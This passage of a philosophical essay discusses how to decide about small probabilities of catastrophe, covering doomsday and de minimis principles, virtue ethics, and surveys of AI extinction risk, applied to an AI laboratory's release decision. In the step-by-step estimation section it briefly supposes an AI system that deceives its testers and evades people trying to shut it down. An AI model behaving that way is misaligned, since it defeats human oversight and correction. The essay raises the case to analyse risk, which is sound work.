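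He also compares the argument to Pascal's case for believing in God, which looks persuasive only if the choice is between Christianity and atheism. A jealous god who damns only Christians is also possible, so a person may be damned either way. Similarly, giving up the research could lead to disaster. If the climate changed, for example, people might need to alter crops quickly to prevent a famine and not know how. The doomsday principle would then forbid both doing the research and abandoning it. The comparison shows that the mere possibility of disaster cannot settle the matter, but it does not show that the two dangers are equal, so a laboratory with a rival still has to ask which catastrophe is more likely.

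Stich takes a milder principle more seriously. Under it, people should stop an activity unless they know "with considerable assurance" that its chance of causing disaster is very low. The laboratory in the release example puts *p*₂, the chance of a fault that testing would miss, at 0.1%, and its critic puts it at 10%. Until the laboratory can explain the difference, it hardly has considerable assurance that the risk is very low, so it would have to hold the system back. Stich objects that this principle ignores benefits.

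Another way to be cautious is to count harm more heavily than benefit, which Stich thinks is often right. In his example, he would have a strong duty not to shoot his neighbor to save his own $5,000 car, but no strong duty to pay the neighbor's $5,000 gambling debt to stop a bookmaker from shooting him. But the distinction between harming and failing to help depends on what would normally happen. A ban on research harms the patients the research would have saved if such research normally continues, but harms nobody if there is normally no such research. Patients waiting for medicines from AI are in the same position, so this kind of caution gives no clear answer until someone decides what counts as normal.

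### Estimating a disaster step by step

Stich is fairly optimistic that scientists can put a limit on an unfamiliar risk. An epidemic would require researchers to make a dangerous bacterium, which would then have to escape, survive in nature and outcompete other microbes. Experiments can measure the chances of escape and survival, and their product is an upper limit on the risk. For the other steps, he would use the highest estimate that a responsible scientist could defend. If the benefits still outweigh the risk, they would also outweigh it on any lower estimate.

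An AI laboratory could try the same method. Suppose a catastrophe requires that the system has a dangerous fault, that the tests miss it, that the system acts on it, and that nobody stops the system in time. If each step has a 10% chance, the total is 0.01%. However, the multiplication works only if each probability assumes that the earlier steps have already happened. A system that can deceive its testers is probably also good at evading the people trying to shut it down. If the last three steps each had a 50% chance once there was a fault, the total would be

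0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 1.25%

which is 125 times higher. Bacteria do not behave differently when scientists are measuring them, so the method suits them better.

### Risks too small to count

Defenders of precaution usually avoid the doomsday argument by requiring a threat to be realistic, as Gardiner and Resnik do. Regulators often set a numerical threshold instead. Several American agencies, for instance, treat a lifetime cancer risk of one in a million as small enough to ignore. Such a de minimis threshold leaves an agency time for one-in-a-thousand dangers, which it would not have if it pursued every one-in-a-billion danger.

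The result depends on how people divide up a risk, which was also the problem when the laboratory listed ten kinds of hidden fault separately. People can also divide a risk by source, period or victim. If drinking water contains 300 chemicals, each with a one-in-ten-million chance per year of giving someone cancer, a regulator who checks them one at a time may ignore them all. Together, the chemicals give a person who drinks the water for 70 years about a one-in-500 chance of cancer. Similarly, a flood with a 1% chance each year has about a 26% chance of happening at least once during a 30-year mortgage.

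Stefánsson and Lundgren (2020), in *Against the De Minimis Principle*, conclude that such thresholds have no place in a theory of how people should decide. They argue that a threshold will either lead people to ignore risks they should not ignore, such as the certain death of a person, or be impossible for ordinary people with limited information to use. For example, if a product is sure to kill exactly one of its ten million users, each user's risk is one in ten million, and a regulator who considers users separately will ignore the death. She can avoid this by adding up the risk over all users, but then she should presumably also add it up over products, companies and years, and few people know enough to do that.

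The philosopher Martin Smith argues in *In Defence of Normic De Minimis Expected Utility Theory* that people may ignore outcomes that are sufficiently abnormal, rather than those that are sufficiently improbable. An outcome is abnormal if it would call for a special explanation. A careful driver hitting a tree on an empty road would call for one, but a particular ticket winning a lottery would not, even at odds of millions to one. Software often has faults that testers miss, so on this view a laboratory could not ignore *p*₂, and splitting the fault into ten kinds would not make any of them more abnormal. It is much harder to say whether the destruction of humanity by such a fault would be abnormal, because a technology this new has no normal course of events.

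Carter and Peterson (2014), in *On the Epistemology of the Precautionary Principle*, find it puzzling how to defend a plausible precautionary principle that a de minimis rule would not invalidate. Part of the difficulty is that people appeal to precaution when they do not know how likely a threat is, but they need at least a rough probability to tell whether it falls below the rule's threshold. The laboratory and its critic can avoid this problem because 0.1% and 10% are both far above one in a million.

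### What a virtuous person may expect

A virtuous person has no fixed probability below which she ignores a risk. According to *A Virtue Ethical Account of Making Decisions about Risk*, if a harm is improbable, she may reasonably expect or hope that it will not happen, and she can act without worrying about it. Most people think this way about the risk of a crash when they drive to work.

Athanassoulis and Ross then make an exception for outcomes that "ought never (or almost never) to be risked". For these, they say, it matters little what anyone could reasonably expect. They think decision-makers are right to be swayed against risking a serious accident at a nuclear power station because the results would be so terrible, even though an accident is unlikely and the risk might be worth taking if judged by reasonable expectations.

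These two ideas conflict in the release example. If the director releases the system after a year's delay, there is a 99.9% chance that no catastrophe follows, so she can reasonably expect none. But a catastrophe that kills a large part of humanity is surely among the outcomes that people should almost never risk. She may go ahead under the first idea but must shelve the system under the second.

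Athanassoulis and Ross give the second idea priority when the harm is bad enough, but do not say how bad it must be. If "never" is meant strictly, the exception becomes the doomsday principle that Stich rejected. The word "almost" prevents this, but then the director has to decide whether hers is one of the rare cases, and she must consider the probability to do so. Many governments have evidently decided that their nuclear reactors are among the rare cases, since more than 400 are operating around the world.

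The choice is harder still if the alternatives are also dangerous. Athanassoulis and Ross note that fossil fuels looked like a good alternative to nuclear power until people became concerned about global warming. Someone who rejects nuclear power to avoid an accident may contribute to a different disaster. Similarly, a laboratory that shelves its AI system may leave AI development to a careless rival.

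Practical judgement can still help with small probabilities. Suppose two systems each have an estimated 0.1% chance of catastrophe, but one estimate is based on long experience with nearly identical systems and the other on an engineer's guess. A follower of expected utility treats the two figures alike once she has settled on them. A humble person trusts the first more and also asks whether the same benefit could be achieved more safely. These are good reasons to treat improbable harms differently, but they don't help her decide when the evidence is equally good and there is no safer option.

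### Setting decision theory aside

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel suggests that people should sometimes decide without a formula. In *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks* (2024), he says that people faced with the devil's trades have a fourth option besides recklessness, timidity and non-transitivity. They can reject formal approaches to the choice altogether.

He sees decision theory as a tool for certain kinds of decision, not as a test of whether someone is rational. Physicists have not reconciled quantum mechanics with general relativity, though both are very well confirmed, and it is reasonable not to apply both to every problem. People made rational choices for hundreds of thousands of years without any formal theory. Many enthusiasts for decision theory already accept that it fails for games with infinite expected value.

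Schwitzgebel and Jacob Barandes have argued that, on standard physics, almost every action probably has infinitely many good and bad consequences. The expected value of anything a person does would then be infinity plus minus infinity, which can't guide a decision. Schwitzgebel concludes that people may disregard the extremely distant future and, for similar reasons, extremely small probabilities. He gives no exact threshold for either, and says that the level of improbability below which expected value reasoning fails can't be made precise.

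The philosopher Richard Chappell objected in the comments on the post that dropping the mathematics doesn't remove the problem. If a person is disposed to respond in some way to each of the devil's offers, her responses will be reckless, timid or non-transitive, whether or not she writes them down. Schwitzgebel answered that he doesn't have to commit in advance. He would accept ten years and refuse the enormous payoff at the far end. He thinks transitivity is generally reasonable but doesn't promise to respect it in every conceivable case. He is also not sure that he could understand an offer of 10⁵⁰⁰ years of life, or that the person living them would still be him.

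Schwitzgebel's answer is persuasive about the devil, whom nobody expects to meet, but less helpful to a laboratory that has to decide next month and whose risk estimates run from 0.1% to 10%. He loses nothing by waiting to see how he would respond to a magic ticket, but regulators and the public have good reason to want a laboratory to say in advance at what level of risk it would stop.

### A mean between recklessness and timidity

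Every transitive ranking is reckless, timid or both, in the technical sense of those words. So no transitive ranking can take a middle position between recklessness and timidity, like the one Aristotle gives courage between cowardice and rashness.

A mean is still possible among timid rankings. A few exotic cases are enough to make a ranking timid, so timid people can differ enormously in when they stop responding to higher stakes. Suppose the laboratory puts a limit on how much any catastrophe can count, and the one it fears is bad enough to reach that limit. The limit then determines how low *p*₂ must be before the laboratory prefers delaying the system to shelving it:

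| Most that any catastrophe can count | Delay is better than shelving if *p*₂ is below |
|---|---|
| 10,000 units | about 0.9% |
| 10 million units | about one in 110,000 |
| 10¹² units | about one in 11 billion |

The lowest limit seems callous, because the laboratory would give no extra weight to catastrophes far worse than the one in the original example. The highest seems cowardly, because almost any frightening story could stop the laboratory's work. A virtuous person might choose a limit in between, but Aristotle's account does not specify which one, and any limit has the strange results of timidity.

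A virtue ethicist can reply that a person of good character judges the case in front of her and does not rank prospects in general. Beckstead and Thomas's result applies to complete rankings, so it does not apply to someone who has none. This is logically correct, but the lack of a complete ranking makes it harder to be consistent.

A series of reasonable decisions can add up to a terrible one. Suppose a laboratory can keep making its system ten times more useful by accepting another 0.1% chance of catastrophe. Each step looks worthwhile, but after 700 steps the chance of catastrophe is about 50%. To avoid this, the laboratory's director has to refuse a step that looks just like the one she accepted before it. A prudent director would therefore set a limit on the total risk before taking the first step, even if the exact figure is somewhat arbitrary. Sensible people do something similar when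 they decide before a party how much they will drink, although one more glass never makes much difference.

Judging each case separately can also be wasteful. The laboratory might give up 10 units of benefit to test one system, lowering the chance of catastrophe by 0.01 percentage points, and then skip a test of another system that would have lowered it by 0.1 points at a loss of only 1 unit. Doing the second test instead of the first would have kept 9 more units and reduced the risk by a further 0.09 points. Yet each decision might have seemed reasonable to the people who made it. A wise director would compare the two tests, but she would then be starting to rank prospects, which practical judgement was supposed to make unnecessary.

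### Is the risk from AI tiny?

These puzzles are most troubling for probabilities such as one in a billion, and most published estimates of the danger from AI are much higher. In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. One question asked for the probability that future advances in AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% among the 1,321 people who answered it. According to the survey's report, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question's wording, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. Even among those who thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, 48% gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad ones.

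Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports the complaint that a preoccupation with speculative futures distracts people from harms that AI already does, such as discrimination and loss of privacy. That may be true, but it does not show that the survey's 5% figure is too high. AI Impacts, which ran the survey, defends the figure in its *FAQ* by noting that four wordings of the question gave similar medians, three of 5% and one of 10%. This is a good answer to the suspicion that one badly worded question produced the result, but it does not show that AI researchers are good at predicting the fate of humanity, which is outside their training.

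The answer also depends heavily on who is asked. The audience at a public event on AI risk at Harvard University gave a mean of 50.5% before the discussion began, in response to a slightly different question. They had chosen to attend, so they were probably more worried than most people. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (November 2026) described putting the 2023 question to 241 models from 33 developers. The models were trained on human writing, including writing about these surveys, so their agreement on a figure near 10% is weak evidence about the risk.

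Individual estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe range from near 0% to near 100%. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists Yann LeCun at below 0.01%, Yoshua Bengio at 20%, Yudkowsky at above 95% and Roman Yampolskiy at 99.9%. Some of the spread comes from different definitions, since people may be estimating extinction, humanity's permanent loss of power or any existential catastrophe.

The best-known recent estimate came in September 2026 from Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic. After his colleague Jacob Coxon resigned and accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives, Hubinger agreed that AI could kill everyone and put the chance at "greater than 10 percent within the next decade" (Fortune, 2026). He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. That month, The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving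 systems despite safety risk* reported that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind also put the risk of extinction at 10% or more, and called that "ridiculously high". Both men work on AI safety, a field that attracts people who already think the danger is great.

Some writers doubt that such numbers mean much. In *Stop trusting the extinction math*, Shendruk (2026) objects that no data support them and that a figure like 10% makes a wild claim sound scientific. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* points out that Hubinger was giving a personal estimate and that many serious researchers would give a far lower one. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) says that inside an AI lab, 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty, though almost nobody would accept those odds from an aircraft manufacturer.

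The skeptics are right that nobody has measured the risk, but the same lack of data counts against anyone who says it is one in a billion. A person would need good evidence to dismiss the danger as tiny, and the estimates disagree too much to provide it. Many researchers seem unwilling to dismiss it. In November, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favored slowing or stopping frontier development.

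Even LeCun's figure is too large to cause the paradoxes of tiny probabilities. His upper limit of 0.01% is 100 times the one-in-a-million threshold that regulators use for cancer. If the laboratory in the release example faced a total chance of catastrophe of 0.01%, releasing immediately would have an expected utility of about 99 and delaying at most 90, so it should release, but at 10% it should not. The two sides would disagree about what to do because they disagree about the facts, and neither would need a theory of tiny probabilities.

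### One release, a hundred releases and one career

None of these figures is the probability that the next release will cause a catastrophe. Hubinger's estimate covers a decade of work by every developer. According to City AM's *Anthropic researcher quits as colleague warns AI could ‘kill all humans’*, he considers the risk from current models low and fears a superintelligence that arises when AI systems repeatedly improve themselves. Using 10% as *p*₂ in the release example would therefore be a mistake for a system available today.

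It would also be a mistake to take comfort from the low risk of each release. If 100 releases each have an independent 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 9.5%

A director who estimates 0.1% for her own system and a researcher who estimates 10% for the decade may therefore agree completely.

| Risk of each release | 10 releases | 100 releases | 1,000 releases |
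|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 9.5% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | over 99.9% |

The table assumes that the releases are independent and equally risky, and real ones may be neither. If all 100 systems shared one hidden property, so that either every release would cause a catastrophe or none would, the total risk would stay at 0.1%. The risk could also grow as systems become more capable. Suppose 90 releases have a 0.01% risk each and the last ten have a 1% risk each. The total is about 10.4%, and nearly all of it comes from the last ten. A developer who had completed the first 90 safely would have learned almost nothing about the risk of the last ten.

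Practical judgement is weakest when many people each take a small risk. Each of 100 directors could reasonably expect her own release to go well, with a 99.9% chance of being right, but someone looking at all the releases together would have much less reason for confidence. A humble director can partly correct for this by asking how many others are taking the same risk. A regulator is better placed because it can see all the releases and limit the total risk.

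It has to be clear whether the risk limit applies to each release or to all of them together. Under the proportionate version of the precautionary principle, a limit of 0.5% for each release would permit all 100 releases at a risk of 0.1% each. If the limit were 1% for all 100 together, each release could carry a risk of only about 0.01%, and the laboratory's plan to release its system after a year's delay would exceed that tenfold.

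The same arithmetic applies to one person's career. Suppose the total risk of extinction is 10% and a safety researcher can reduce it by one part in 10,000, which is 0.001 percentage points, or one in 100,000. She will almost certainly make no difference to whether humanity survives, but with eight billion people alive, her work saves 80,000 lives on average, not counting anyone not yet born. If she ignored every probability below one in 10,000, she would not do the work, and neither would 10,000 researchers like her who reasoned the same way. An engineer whose work increases the risk by one in 100,000 is just as unlikely to cause the catastrophe, and the expected loss is also 80,000 lives.
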